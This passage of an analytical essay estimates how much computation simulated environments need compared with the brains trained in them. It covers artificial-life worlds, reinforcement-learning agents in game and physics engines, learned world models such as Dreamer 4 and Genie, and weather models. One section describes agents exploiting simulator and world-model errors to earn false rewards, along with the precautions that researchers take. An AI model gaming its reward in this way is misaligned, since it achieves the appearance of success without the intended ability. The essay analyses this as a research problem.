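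Other researchers have used foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad collections of data, to search for promising worlds. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) examined all 262,144 variants of the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. A model trained on images and captions scored each world on how much it kept producing pictures unlike its earlier ones. The original Game of Life ranked in the top 5%. The researchers did not try this in Lenia, a smoother relative of the game, or in simulated flocks, because early experiments suggested novelty was hard to sustain there. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) works with Lenia, using a second model to propose a series of new targets. Both methods assess worlds by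 their appearance, but a world can keep looking new without containing anything that learns or solves problems.

*Digital Red Queen* used a language model to write mutations for programs in Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Programs that the model wrote without evolution beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written opponents. The researchers then evolved a specialist against each opponent. Together, the specialists beat 89% of the opponents, but a typical specialist could beat or draw with only 28%. Evolving each new program against all the previous winners produced better all-rounders, including one that beat 80% of the human-written programs in a larger test set.

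### Why novelty stalls

These worlds vary enormously in how much computation they use, but all have produced only modest behaviour. The figures below for Avida, BFF and the grid world are upper limits or estimates based on the size and length of the runs.

| World | Work in one run | Most complex behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | up to 3 × 10^9 instructions | parasitism, resistance, cooperation and cheating |
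| Avida | 10^10 instructions | comparing two strings of bits |
| BFF | up to 9 × 10^12 instructions | self-copying |
| Grid world of Bejjani and colleagues | up to 4 × 10^19 FLOP | long foraging trips, hunting by sight |

Tensen and colleagues blame the field's slow progress on a lack of both realistic physics and computing power. The experiments give some support to the computing power explanation. Bejjani and colleagues found that, under the same rules, behaviours emerged more reliably in larger worlds. But enlarging a world also increases the population and the number of births, and makes extinction less likely, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered. Results from Avida also show that extra attempts can be useless when intermediate steps aren't rewarded, at least within the tens of millions of genomes tested.

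Poor search methods are another possible cause. Knierim and colleagues tested this most directly and found that a better choice of random bytes made the search for a replicator about 300 times faster. But this result concerns only the first replicator, and the difficulty in Tierra came long after that. In the Core War experiments, which bear on later stages, removing the part of the search that preserved a variety of strategies made the results worse, so the search method matters there. Yet separate runs drifted towards similar behaviour even with a language model proposing the changes. Each run slowed partly because each new opponent made up a smaller share of all opponents. A language model also brings existing human knowledge, so its success is weak evidence of what blind mutation could achieve.

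The case for a richer environment is strongest if "richer" means offering more useful challenges. Rewards made the difference in Avida, the sequence of courses in POET, and a growing set of opponents in Core War. None of these experiments made the physics more realistic. None of the experiments described here tested fidelity directly, which would require evolving the same creatures with the same rewards and the same amount of computation while changing only the physics.

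No world of this kind has evolved general intelligence. This doesn't show that low fidelity was the reason, because the worlds also lacked much else. Worlds with bodies and physics haven't evolved it either. Even the largest run in the table used at least 21 orders of magnitude less computation than the evolution anchor. Its creatures had networks with at most 25,000 parameters and no memory, so they could not have learned from experience during their lives, however realistic their world was.

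## Agents trained in game and physics engines

Unlike the creatures in the grid world, which changed only when they reproduced, a network trained by reinforcement learning changes during its lifetime. Since about 2018, researchers have used this method to train much larger networks inside commercial games and physics engines. Several of these projects published their hardware and running times, so we can estimate the environment ratio for systems that people have built.

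### The training loop

At each step, a simulator produces an observation, such as the positions of nearby objects. A neural network turns the observation into an action, and the simulator computes what happens next. After many steps, a training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that actions followed by rewards become more likely. According to course slides from Stanford (2023), a network needs billions of steps to outperform hand-written methods, even at a task as simple as navigating to a given point.

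Running a network takes about two FLOP per parameter at each step, one multiplication and one addition. Updating it takes about six more, because the training program runs the network again, then works backwards to find how each parameter affected the result. Cotra's anchor counts the compute used to run brains and has no separate entry for learning, so the simulator's compute is worth comparing both with running the network alone and with running and updating it.

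### OpenAI Five

In April 2019, the program OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained it. The program played mostly against itself, for about 45,000 years of game time by OpenAI's count. CPUs ran the games, while one pool of GPUs ran its neural network and another updated it. Each hero had its own copy of the network, which by the end of training had 159 million parameters and chose an action 7.5 times per second of play.

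In 2018, OpenAI reported playing 180 years of Dota a day on 128,000 processor cores and 256 GPUs. That gives the processor time for each second of play:

128,000 core-days ÷ (180 × 365 days of play) ≈ 2 core-seconds

The company later retrained the final version from scratch on 51,200 processors. The batch sizes and dates of that run imply about 1.6 core-seconds, so the figure seems sound. Running the final network for both teams takes:

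10 heroes × 7.5 actions × 2 × 1.59 × 10^8 parameters ≈ 2.4 × 10^10 FLOP per second of play

Updating adds about 7 × 10^10 FLOP. The same rule gives 8 × 10^21 FLOP for updates in the first 42 days of the retraining, reasonably close to the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP that Berner and colleagues counted for the whole run.

Nobody counted the game's own operations. A server core of that period could perform at most about 6 × 10^10 FLOP/s, but game code consists largely of comparisons and memory lookups, so 10^9 FLOP/s is a more realistic guess. Berner and colleagues also give a rough breakdown of spending, with about 30% each for running the games, running the network and updating it. The environment ratio depends heavily on which of these measures one uses:

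| Measure | Game ÷ running the network | Game ÷ running and updating |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 | 0.5 |
| FLOP, at 10^9 per core | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| FLOP, at each core's maximum | 5 | 1.3 |

Cotra's understanding that agents and game engines use similar amounts of computation is therefore accurate if computation is measured in money, but the game probably took far fewer FLOP than the network. The two measures give different results because arithmetic costs far more on an ordinary processor than on a GPU. The evolution anchor counts only FLOP, so it doesn't reflect that difference in price.

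OpenAI also reduced the computation the game needed by not rendering it. The network instead received about 16,000 numbers describing what a player could see, because rendering every frame would have multiplied the project's computing needs "many-fold". Animals don't receive a list of nearby objects and their positions. A simulation that had to produce images for them would have a higher ratio of environment compute to network compute, though the larger networks needed to interpret the images could offset the increase.

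### Hide-and-seek

Dota is a commercial game with many rules. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested whether competition alone would produce complex behaviour in a much simpler world. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around a walled area simulated in MuJoCo, a physics engine for rigid objects. Both teams could push boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they were not rewarded for using them. Hiders scored a point at each moment when no seeker could see any of them, and seekers scored when at least one hider was visible.

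Six strategies appeared in turn. At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes, and after another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb in. Hiders then moved the ramps far away and locked them before building. By 380 million games, seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, because the program let them move themselves even when they were off the ground. Hiders responded by locking the boxes too.

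The network had only 1.6 million parameters. Reaching the fourth strategy took 31.7 billion steps over 34 hours, or about 260,000 steps a second. Baker and colleagues do not report how many processors they used, but OpenAI says the experiment ran on the same training infrastructure as OpenAI Five. *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation* (Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI's published simulator ran at 6,900 steps a second on a 32-thread desktop processor. At that rate, matching the original speed would have taken nearly 40 such processors.

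Shacklett and colleagues then rebuilt the game so that the simulation and the training could share a single GPU. In preliminary training runs, the environment took 54% of the running time and the network took 46%, a ratio of about 1.2. This is the cleanest measurement available because both ran on the same GPU.

Counting operations gives a lower ratio of simulator to network compute. The GPU can perform about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the simulator used a third of that capacity to produce 1.9 million steps a second, which is at most about 1.4 × 10^7 operations per step. Running the network for five players takes at least 1.6 × 10^7 operations per step, and updating it brings the total to about 6.4 × 10^7. The ratio is therefore about 0.9 for running the network alone and 0.2 when updating is included. The true ratios may be lower still, because the network applies some of its parameters several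 times per step, once for each object in view.

In both projects, then, the environment took about as much time or money as the network, and probably less arithmetic.

### How the ratio changes with network size

A physics engine does the same work whether the network controlling a body is large or small. This makes it easy to calculate what would happen if the rebuilt hide-and-seek world had players with other networks:

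| Parameters per player | FLOP to run five players for one step | Environment ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (a small robot controller) | 10^6 | 14 |
| 1.6 million (the original network) | 1.6 × 10^7 | 0.9 |
| 159 million (the size of OpenAI Five) | 1.6 × 10^9 | 0.009 |
| 1 billion | 10^10 | 0.0014 |

The simulator does 14 times as much arithmetic as the small controller, but only about a seven-hundredth as much as a network with a billion parameters. Similarly, a graphics card's computation is trivial compared with a human brain's but enormous compared with a worm's.

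OpenAI's hardware shows a similar pattern. To train a robot hand to turn a cube, the company used 6,144 processor cores and eight GPUs, or 768 cores per GPU. Its Dota project used 500 cores per GPU in mid-2018, when the network had about 43 million parameters, and 50 per GPU in the 2019 retraining, when the network had 159 million. A larger network would be expected to lower the ratio, but it can't explain the whole drop, since the company changed much else in the meantime.

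Cotra argues that developers could put larger models into existing games, which would make the environment's share of compute negligible. It is less clear whether they would gain anything by doing so. VentureBeat reports that increasing the hide-and-seek network from 0.5 million to 5.8 million parameters made it learn from 2.2 times fewer samples. The larger network needs nearly 12 times as much computation per sample, so it uses about five times as much network computation to learn the same behaviour. It therefore reduces total compute only when the simulator accounts for most of the budget.

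Developers' choice of network size may explain why the simulation and the network used similar amounts of compute. When the simulation uses most of the compute, a developer can enlarge the network with little effect on the total, but has reason to shrink it if the network uses most. A ratio near one would then reflect a sensible allocation of compute, and we could infer little from it about a rerun of evolution, in which most of the brains are tiny however much compute is available.

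Baker and colleagues say that their world probably has no strategies beyond the six, so a larger network would probably learn the same ones. A billion-parameter player would have a tiny environment ratio there, but running and updating five of them for the 115 billion steps it takes to see every strategy would occupy a GPU working at 10^14 FLOP/s for nearly a year and a half. The original network could do it in about a day and a half on one GPU.

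### Moving simulators onto graphics chips

Most game engines simulate one world at a time on a CPU. To train a network quickly, researchers used to run thousands of copies of the engine, collect their observations, send them to a GPU and wait for the actions to come back. Newer simulators run entirely on the GPU, where a single program advances thousands of worlds together and the observations are already in the memory the network reads from.

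Simply moving the worlds to a GPU doesn't work. A GPU is fast when neighbouring threads perform the same operation on neighbouring data. If each thread runs its own world, one may be resolving a collision while the next is working out what a player can see, and the chip spends most of its time waiting. Shacklett and colleagues instead perform one kind of calculation for every world before starting the next. They compared several versions of hide-and-seek:

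| Version | Hardware | Steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's published simulator | 32-thread processor | 6,900 |
| Rewritten | the same processor | 160,000 |
| Rewritten, each world on its own thread | one GPU | 45,000 |
| Rewritten, all worlds advanced together | one GPU | 1.9 million |

The new version is about 275 times faster in total. Rewriting the game made it 23 times faster on the same hardware, because OpenAI's version spent much of its time in slow Python code that handled the rules and observations around the physics engine. Simulating the worlds in parallel on a GPU made it another 12 times faster. At this speed, simulating the 100 million games played before agents first use ramps takes about three and a half hours instead of 40 days.

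Robotics saw similar gains. *Isaac Gym* describes a simulator that ran OpenAI's cube-turning task on a single A100 GPU. A network without memory reached 20 successful turns in a row in about 50 minutes, compared with 30 hours on OpenAI's cluster. A network with memory reached 40 in about three hours, compared with 17 hours on the cluster. Part of the improvement came from hardware, because the A100 is newer than the cluster's eight GPUs.

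By 2025, researchers were using GPU simulators for many kinds of robots. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) combines a GPU version of the physics engine used for hide-and-seek with a program that renders images for many worlds at once. It can use a single GPU to train a robot to act on camera images, and some of the resulting skills worked on real robot arms without further training. *GPUDrive* (2024) simulates traffic scenes from a large collection of recorded driving at more than a million steps a second, and trains simulated drivers for a single scene within minutes.

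The simplest worlds run fastest. On the same GPU, Shacklett and colleagues reached 40 million steps a second in a cooking game on a grid and 3.4 billion in the classic task of balancing a pole on a cart. Hide-and-seek is slower but still far simpler than a natural habitat. Its players are spheres that receive the exact position and speed of every object in view, plus readings from 30 distance sensors, and its boxes never bend, break or rot.

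These methods also work best with many small, separate worlds, whereas an ecosystem puts many creatures into one. When Shacklett and colleagues added players to each hide-and-seek world, player-steps per second rose up to about ten players and then fell. The program has to check whether each player can see every other player, so 40 players need about 16 times as many checks as ten. A simulated ecosystem would have to limit the checks to near neighbours, as Tensen and colleagues did for their swimming creatures.

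None of this necessarily lowers the environment ratio in FLOP. The rebuilt hide-and-seek world still performs millions of operations per step, but it now runs them on a cheaper kind of chip with much less waste. This saves money and time, the measures by which simulators had looked expensive and slow.

### Training on millions of tasks

Training on hide-and-seek produced surprising behaviour but little general ability. Baker and colleagues gave their trained players five new tests, such as counting boxes that had disappeared behind a wall or returning to a starting point after locking a box. They retrained part or all of the network on each test and compared it with networks that had never played hide-and-seek. The earlier training helped slightly in three tests and did not help in the other two.

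In 2021, DeepMind introduced XLand, which gave players a broader range of experience. XLand generates three-dimensional landscapes and combines them with other players and goals built from simple conditions, such as standing near a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. Each player in the final generation trained for 200 billion steps on 3.4 million tasks, drawn from about 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds. The training program kept selecting tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the player's current ability, much as POET did with its obstacle courses.

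The players then scored at least some reward on every generated test task except a handful that were impossible even for people. They also coped with games that the researchers had written by hand and kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. Scoring some reward is a weak test, and all the test tasks used the same objects and movements as the training tasks. Even so, the players' skills transferred much more widely than those produced by training on hide-and-seek, although the physics was no more realistic.

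AdA, a 2023 follow-up, added a memory of earlier attempts and a space of more than 10^40 possible tasks. Its agents could improve at an unfamiliar task over a few tries, about as quickly as people did, without changing their parameters. Performance rose with larger networks and larger pools of training tasks. This result is closer to what a rerun of evolution would have to achieve, because training produced a network that could itself learn within a lifetime.

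DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) uses a version of the Gemini language model to follow instructions in commercial video games, and it roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate. Much of its ability comes from text and images that people made, so its success doesn't show what an agent could learn from a game world alone.

### What the designers supplied

People chose every one of these worlds and decided what to reward in them, work that isn't included in any count of FLOP. Dota 2 had been in development for over a decade and contains hundreds of thousands of lines of game logic. Berner and colleagues used their knowledge of the game to list rewards for things good players try to do, such as collecting gold and destroying towers. They wrote fixed rules for buying items and allowed only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

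Some of this help was not essential. In a smaller experiment with rewards only for winning and losing, the network still learned to beat a hand-written opponent consistently, though it needed many more games. In hide-and-seek, small changes to the environment could have large effects. With no walls, and with the number, shape and starting positions of the objects fixed, only two of the six strategies appeared. Giving each player its own locks, instead of having teammates share them, could greatly increase the training required.

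Part of the computation used in design work can be estimated from OpenAI Five. Its updates took about 770 petaflop/s-days, or 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, while its developers kept changing the game version, the observations and the network. Retraining with the finished design from the start took only 150 petaflop/s-days, and the retrained agent won more than 98% of its games against the original. Finding the right set-up therefore multiplied the computation by about five, excluding small trial runs that nobody counted.

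Building a fast simulator also takes skilled labour. The Stanford lecture slides *High-Throughput World Simulation for Agent Training* (2025) list knowledge of the task, skill in GPU programming and a great deal of engineering time among the requirements for building one from scratch. Shacklett and colleagues designed their system partly to reduce this burden. Developers write rules for a single world or object, and the system runs them in parallel.

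The labour of designing worlds would add little to the evolution anchor. If a thousand people spent ten years on it, and their brains computed around the clock at Cotra's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, the total would be 3 × 10^26 FLOP. That is several thousand times what OpenAI Five used for its updates, but a negligible part of the anchor's 10^41 FLOP.

The more serious objection is that the designers used their own knowledge to help the agents learn. The hide-and-seek designers gave players ramps to climb and boxes that lock in place, and the Dota designers rewarded gold because they knew the game. A blind process would not have had this help. The help is legitimate in an estimate of how much computation people need to build an intelligent machine, because people can provide it. But the low environment ratios in these projects come from worlds that people designed with particular skills or games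 in mind.

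## Simulators learned from data

OpenAI and DeepMind trained the agents described so far in worlds whose rules people had written by hand. A world model is a neural network that learns the rules from recordings, by training to predict how an environment responds to actions. If it predicts well enough, developers can use it as the environment.

A typical world model runs in a loop. An encoder compresses the current scene, such as a frame of video, into a short list of numbers. A second network uses these numbers, those for the last few moments, and the agent's latest action to predict the numbers for the next moment. A decoder turns the prediction back into a picture. The prediction then joins the record of recent moments, and the loop repeats.

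During training, a program compares each prediction with what came next in the recording and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the error. When the trained model serves as an environment, there is no recording to correct its predictions against, so it bases each prediction on its earlier ones.

### Learned weather models

Weather forecasting is the easiest place to measure how much compute a learned simulator saves, because forecasters run learned and numerical models side by side. A learned weather model has no agent acting in it, but otherwise it runs the same loop. Google DeepMind's GraphCast simulates the global atmosphere in six-hour steps, while a numerical model with 10-kilometre cells needs steps of about 75 seconds.

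For large-scale weather, the best learned models are now more accurate than the numerical ones. Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, compared five-day forecasts of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, roughly halfway up the atmosphere by weight. They scored each forecast's skill as 1/(1 + ξ), where ξ is the forecast's mean squared error divided by the error from predicting the average for the time of year. A learned model called GenCast scored 0.907 (ξ = 0.10), and the numerical high-resolution forecast from ECMWF, the European weather centre, scored 0.878 (ξ = 0.14), so GenCast's squared error was about a quarter smaller. GenCast produces a set of forecasts, and if the score uses their average, part of its lead comes from averaging.

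Animals live near the ground, where the learned models do less well. ECMWF has run a learned system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one since 2025. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, 2026) compared both systems' forecasts with wind measurements from 9,246 weather stations between July and November 2025. The physics-based forecasts were substantially better at every range from one to 15 days. Statistically correcting each system for its past errors narrowed the gap considerably, but the physics-based forecasts remained better at short range.

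AIFS produces a forecast ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousand times less energy, according to Kocsis and Baran. Much of that saving probably comes from its coarser grid. AIFS has cells about 30 kilometres wide and 13 levels of air, compared with 9 kilometres and 137 levels. If work grows with the cube of the horizontal refinement and in proportion to the number of levels, a numerical model that coarse would already need about 400 times less computation:

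(30 ÷ 9)^3 × (137 ÷ 13) ≈ 390

The learned model's advantage is that it stays fairly accurate on a grid so coarse, and with a time step so long, that a numerical model would forecast badly.

GraphCast gives a similar result. Colfescu and colleagues estimate from its running time and hardware that a five-day forecast uses about 0.0011 kilowatt-hours, to within an order of magnitude. At 10^-11 joules per operation, that is about 10^9 FLOP per simulated second. The Earth Simulator's atmosphere model used 4 × 10^11 FLOP per simulated second, or about 7 × 10^9 when scaled down to GraphCast's 28-kilometre cells and 37 levels. GraphCast therefore performs perhaps a seventh as many operations on the same grid.

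These figures leave out training. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that training GraphCast took about 2,900 kilowatt-hours, more than 99% of its total energy use if it then makes four forecasts a day for a year. They also cite an estimate that learned models use between 21 and 1,273 times less energy over a year than a physics-based model, including training. All of these numbers are estimates because no developer of the weather systems they assessed has published a measurement of the energy a forecast uses.

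A rerun of evolution would spread the energy used in training over far more simulation. Covering 10^16 seconds in five-day GraphCast forecasts would take about 25 million kilowatt-hours, and training GraphCast would add about 0.01%. Even a thousand times more training energy would hardly matter, because even numerical models of the atmosphere need negligible computation compared with the brains. Learned simulators would have to help with the parts of the environment that need the most computation, which are the things that creatures touch, eat and flee from.

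### Dreamer 4: practising in a predicted Minecraft

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent called Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without letting it play the game. They trained it on 2,541 hours of video of paid contractors playing, along with the contractors' mouse and keyboard actions. The goal was to collect a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions because they first have to make a series of tools.

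Training had three stages. First, the world model learned to predict the recorded video. Then the researchers added small networks that predicted the players' actions and whether a task had succeeded, producing an agent that imitated the players. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model. Each run started from a recorded scene and continued with predicted ones, and reinforcement learning favoured the actions that led to predicted success.

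Hafner and colleagues then tested the agent in the real game, in 1,000 episodes lasting an hour each. The agent started each episode in a new world, without tools. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a model already trained on large amounts of text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. OpenAI's earlier agent, which learned by imitation from about 100 times as much video, mostly got no further than making sticks.

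Practice inside the world model improved on imitation alone, and it helped most with the hardest items. Since the tests took place in the real game, the agent must have learned something true about Minecraft from a prediction of it. Still, 0.7% is a low success rate. An older agent in the same series had the real game to practise in, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every copy trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, without any human recordings. (The two results aren't directly comparable, because the tests differed.)

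Very little of the recorded video needs to include the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, the world model responded to actions 85% to 100% as accurately as one trained with all of them, depending on the measure. They hope future models could learn mostly from ordinary web video, which shows far more of the world than any game but doesn't record actions.

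### Genie 3, SIMA 2 and Genie 4

Google DeepMind's Genie models already cover a much wider range of scenes. Genie 3 generates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move through it. It runs at 1,280 by 720 pixels and 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter 2025, *Genie 3*). Its worlds stay largely consistent for a few minutes, and it can reproduce a place that went out of view up to about a minute earlier. Nobody programmed this consistency, and the model keeps no three-dimensional map.

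SIMA 2, the Gemini-based agent that follows instructions in video games, has explored some of these worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) reports that the agent did well in realistic streets and landscapes from Genie 3, particularly at finding its way to places it was told to go, although it had been trained only in games and research environments. The team presents this as a demonstration and gives no success rate. Google DeepMind (2025) adds that SIMA 2 could also improve by practising on its own in newly created Genie worlds, with other Gemini models setting tasks and judging the results.

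In late October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced Genie 3's successor, which has sound and more realistic motion. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double the limit of Genie 3. The doubling presumably refers to how far back the model's memory reaches, since Genie 3's worlds already lasted longer than a minute. A separate Gemini model breaks complicated events into steps and monitors the scene to keep the events going as planned.

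According to Google DeepMind's product page, Genie 4 still limits continuous interaction to a few minutes. Objects can change or drift, especially in long sessions, and interactions among several independent agents remain an open research problem. The page lists training agents such as SIMA among future uses. So in late 2026 agents can practise briefly in learned worlds, but a learned world can't yet sustain a population, or even one animal for a day. A three-day nematode generation is about 2,000 times longer than a two-minute session.

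### Computation per simulated second

Dreamer 4 is the easiest of these systems to cost, because Hafner and colleagues published the details. The network that predicts the next frame has 1.6 billion parameters and represents each frame as 256 tokens, or small blocks of numbers. It begins with random noise in place of the next frame and cleans it up in four passes. Minecraft updates 20 times a second. At two FLOP per parameter for each token:

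2 × 1.6 × 10^9 × 256 × 4 × 20 ≈ 6.6 × 10^13 FLOP per simulated second

This omits the work of comparing tokens with one another and of drawing the picture, which the agent doesn't need while it practises. The model's measured speed is 21 frames a second on one H100, which can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a simulated second can't take much more than 10^15 FLOP.

| What the computer simulates | FLOP per simulated second | Compared with Dreamer 4's world model |
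|---|---|---|
| Nematode brain | 10^4 | 7 billion times less |
| Minecraft on an ordinary computer | up to 5 × 10^11 | at least 130 times less |
| Dreamer 4's world model | 6.6 × 10^13 | |
| Human brain | 10^15 | 15 times more |
| One cubic metre of water, atom by atom | 10^48 | 10^34 times more |

The learned version of Minecraft therefore takes at least a hundred times as much computation as Minecraft. The true factor is probably larger, because the figure for the game assumes that it uses the recommended hardware's full capacity. The game also tracks everything within some distance of the player and saves what the player builds, whereas the world model predicts one player's view using only the last 9.6 seconds.

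Learned simulation takes little compute compared with exact physics, and results from weather models suggest that it can also take somewhat less than a good numerical approximation. It doesn't take less than a game engine, because the engine's programmers have already left out nearly all of the physics. A block in Minecraft is a single entry in a table, and a network that predicts the block's next state from pixels does far more arithmetic than a table lookup.

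The comparison could turn out differently for richer scenes. A game engine needs more compute as it adds leaves, cloth and running water, while Dreamer 4 would process 256 tokens per frame for either a bare room or a forest. But a network that predicted forests well would probably have to be larger, and sharper pictures need more tokens. A model the size of Dreamer 4 would need about 3 × 10^14 FLOP per simulated second to produce video at Genie 3's resolution and frame rate, if each token covered the same number of pixels as in Dreamer 4. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give no parameter count for Genie 3, so its actual compute use is unknown.

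Better designs could also reduce the compute a world model needs. Hafner and colleagues started with a standard video model that generated 0.8 frames a second and ended with one that generated 21 on the same chip, with better image quality. Most of the speedup came from using four passes per frame instead of 64. Another speedup of that size would still leave the world model using more compute than the game.

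Running a world model for each animal, like running a graphics card for each, adds little compute for a human-sized brain, at an environment ratio of 0.07, but a prohibitive amount for worms. A copy for each of 10^21 nematodes would bring the total to nearly 10^51 FLOP. A model of touch and smell could be far smaller than one that produces video, but a model that used only as much compute as a worm's brain, 10^4 FLOP/s, would be limited to 500 parameters if it ran ten times a second.

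### Errors that build up

Because a world model's predictions become its inputs, a small mistake in one frame can produce a bigger one in the next. Hafner and colleagues compared several models of Minecraft by asking a person to carry out 16 tasks inside each, such as building a wall or rowing a boat. The player could complete 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's model, compared with five in the best earlier model. After the player placed a few blocks, the earlier model would generate large structures that the player hadn't built. Dreamer 4's model also made mistakes, sometimes changing items the player was carrying into something else.

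Designers can slow the build-up of errors. Hafner and colleagues slightly corrupt the past frames that the model works from, which makes it less sensitive to imperfections in the frames it generates. They also train it to predict the clean frame directly, because the usual method leaves fine-grained errors that accumulate over a long run.

A defender of learned simulators could add that evolution doesn't need accurate forecasts. No numerical model can predict the weather on a given day next year, but climate models can run for simulated centuries because they only have to produce plausible weather. Similarly, a simulated forest can diverge from any real forest as long as it keeps behaving like a forest.

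That deals well with errors in detail, but not with lost information. If a squirrel buries nuts and the model retains no record of them ten seconds later, the squirrel gains nothing by remembering where they are, and selection for memory disappears. An environment for evolving intelligence has to preserve the consequences of actions for at least as long as the creatures could benefit from them. A conventional program could store the positions of objects and leave only their motion and appearance to the learned model. This would probably work, but the simulator would again be partly a game engine.

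### Agents that exploit the model's mistakes

Agents can exploit a world model's errors just as they exploited those of hand-written simulators, as when the seekers in hide-and-seek rode on boxes. If the model wrongly predicts that an action will succeed, that action earns a higher score, so training favours it. In Dreamer 4, a network also predicts the rewards, so agents can exploit errors in those predictions too.

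Hafner and colleagues take two main precautions. They keep a copy of the agent as it was after learning to imitate people, and penalise the practising agent for behaving too differently from that copy. They also train the world model's predictions on an even sample of the recordings. If they used the successful stretches that they teach the agent with, success would be so common in the training data that the model would produce what they call "optimistic generations". The agent's results in the real game suggest that these precautions work reasonably well for behaviour close to what the contractors recorded.

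They would be harder to use in a rerun of evolution, which starts without any skilled behaviour to stay close to and has to discover things that nobody recorded. Evolution also searches much more widely. Suppose one candidate in a million has a quirk that earns it a false reward. A search through a thousand candidates would probably not find one, but 100 million generations of 10,000 candidates would produce about a million of them, and selection would spread the quirk long before the run ended.

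One reply is that developers could regularly test the winners in an environment they trust, add the results to the training data and retrain the model, so that each exploit works only for a while. The trusted environment would be either robots in the physical world or a more exact simulator, and it would require additional money or compute. The other reply is that strange physics needn't prevent intelligence, because a creature could become clever by mastering a world with odd but stable rules. The harmful mistakes are those that make cleverness unnecessary, for example by letting an animal refill an empty berry bush by looking away for ten seconds.

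### Conditions that nobody recorded

World models also predict poorly in conditions that their recordings don't cover. Hafner and colleagues trained a model without any video of the Nether, Minecraft's underworld of lava and red rock, and it did badly on scenes that began there. When they included video of the Nether but no record of the players' actions in it, the model responded to actions there 76% to 80% as accurately as one trained on the full data. The model could therefore apply what it had learned about actions elsewhere to the Nether, but it needed training on video of the Nether to do so.

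Climate researchers face the same problem on the real Earth. Colfescu and colleagues say that learned models have advanced more slowly in climate projection than in weather forecasting, partly because a projection has to cover climates that nobody has observed. Some researchers build known laws, such as the conservation of energy, into the network. Others describe the atmosphere using variables whose relationships should also hold in a warmer climate. Hybrid models simulate the main physics conventionally and use learned components for the rest.

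A rerun of evolution would go much further outside the recorded data. For most of the past 600 million years, for example, there was no grass. Video of the modern Earth shows mainly what people choose to film, and hardly any of it is shot in the soil, where most of the animals in Cotra's estimate live. Video also doesn't record smells, which nematodes rely on to find food.

Other species are the hardest part. A model trained on wildlife films could show antelopes running from a lion at today's speeds. If a faster predator evolved in the simulation, real antelopes would face pressure to evolve too, but the predicted ones would keep running as they did in the films, because the model has learned the results of past evolution between predators and prey and cannot simulate what would come next.

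One answer is to use the learned model only for the physical surroundings. Water, light and falling rocks obeyed the same laws 500 million years ago, so modern recordings are a fair guide to them. The simulation would give every evolving species its own genes and brains, as Polyworld did, and the compute for those brains would count towards the brain term. This seems the most promising arrangement, though the learned model would have to respond to many creatures at once, a problem Google DeepMind says is still unsolved.

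Another answer is that the simulation doesn't need to repeat the Earth's actual history. The modern world supports an intelligent species, so it might be a suitable place to evolve another. But recordings of the modern world are full of people and things they have made, so an agent that learned in a world simulated from them would be learning partly from the results of intelligence.

### Computation inherited from the source

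Recordings let developers skip simulation because something else has already done the work. In video of the real world, that was physics. Learned weather models rely on reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a numerical model, so they inherit computation as well as measurements. Dreamer 4's recordings came from a game engine and the people playing it:

2,541 hours × 3,600 × 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s ≈ 5 × 10^18 FLOP for the game

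2,541 hours × 3,600 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 9 × 10^21 FLOP for the players' brains

By these figures, the players' brains did about 2,000 times as much computation as the game. The recordings capture only a small part of that activity, but they include skilled choices that a beginner would have to discover by trial and error.

People who want to build an intelligent machine can leave this inherited work out of the compute budget, as they can the knowledge of a game's designers, because copying recordings takes almost no computation. Leaving it out is harder to justify in an argument that evolution itself could be rerun with little compute. A world model can reuse what the Earth and its inhabitants have already done, but when a simulation reaches conditions that nobody has recorded, somebody has to compute or observe them.

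## Text and software sandboxes in place of a simulated world

Developers of large language models, the networks behind chatbots and coding assistants, rely on existing records more than anyone else. They train these models mainly on text, images and code that people have already produced, without simulating the world it came from.

Training has two main stages. The first, pretraining, works much as it does for a world model, except that the network learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) instead of the next frame. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes pretraining loss as a measure of how well a model compresses the information in text (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code, and it is the only stage that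 requires an environment that responds to what the model does.

### Reading a token

Learning from one token takes the usual six FLOP per parameter. PaLM has 540 billion parameters:

6 × 5.4 × 10^11 ≈ 3 × 10^12 FLOP per token

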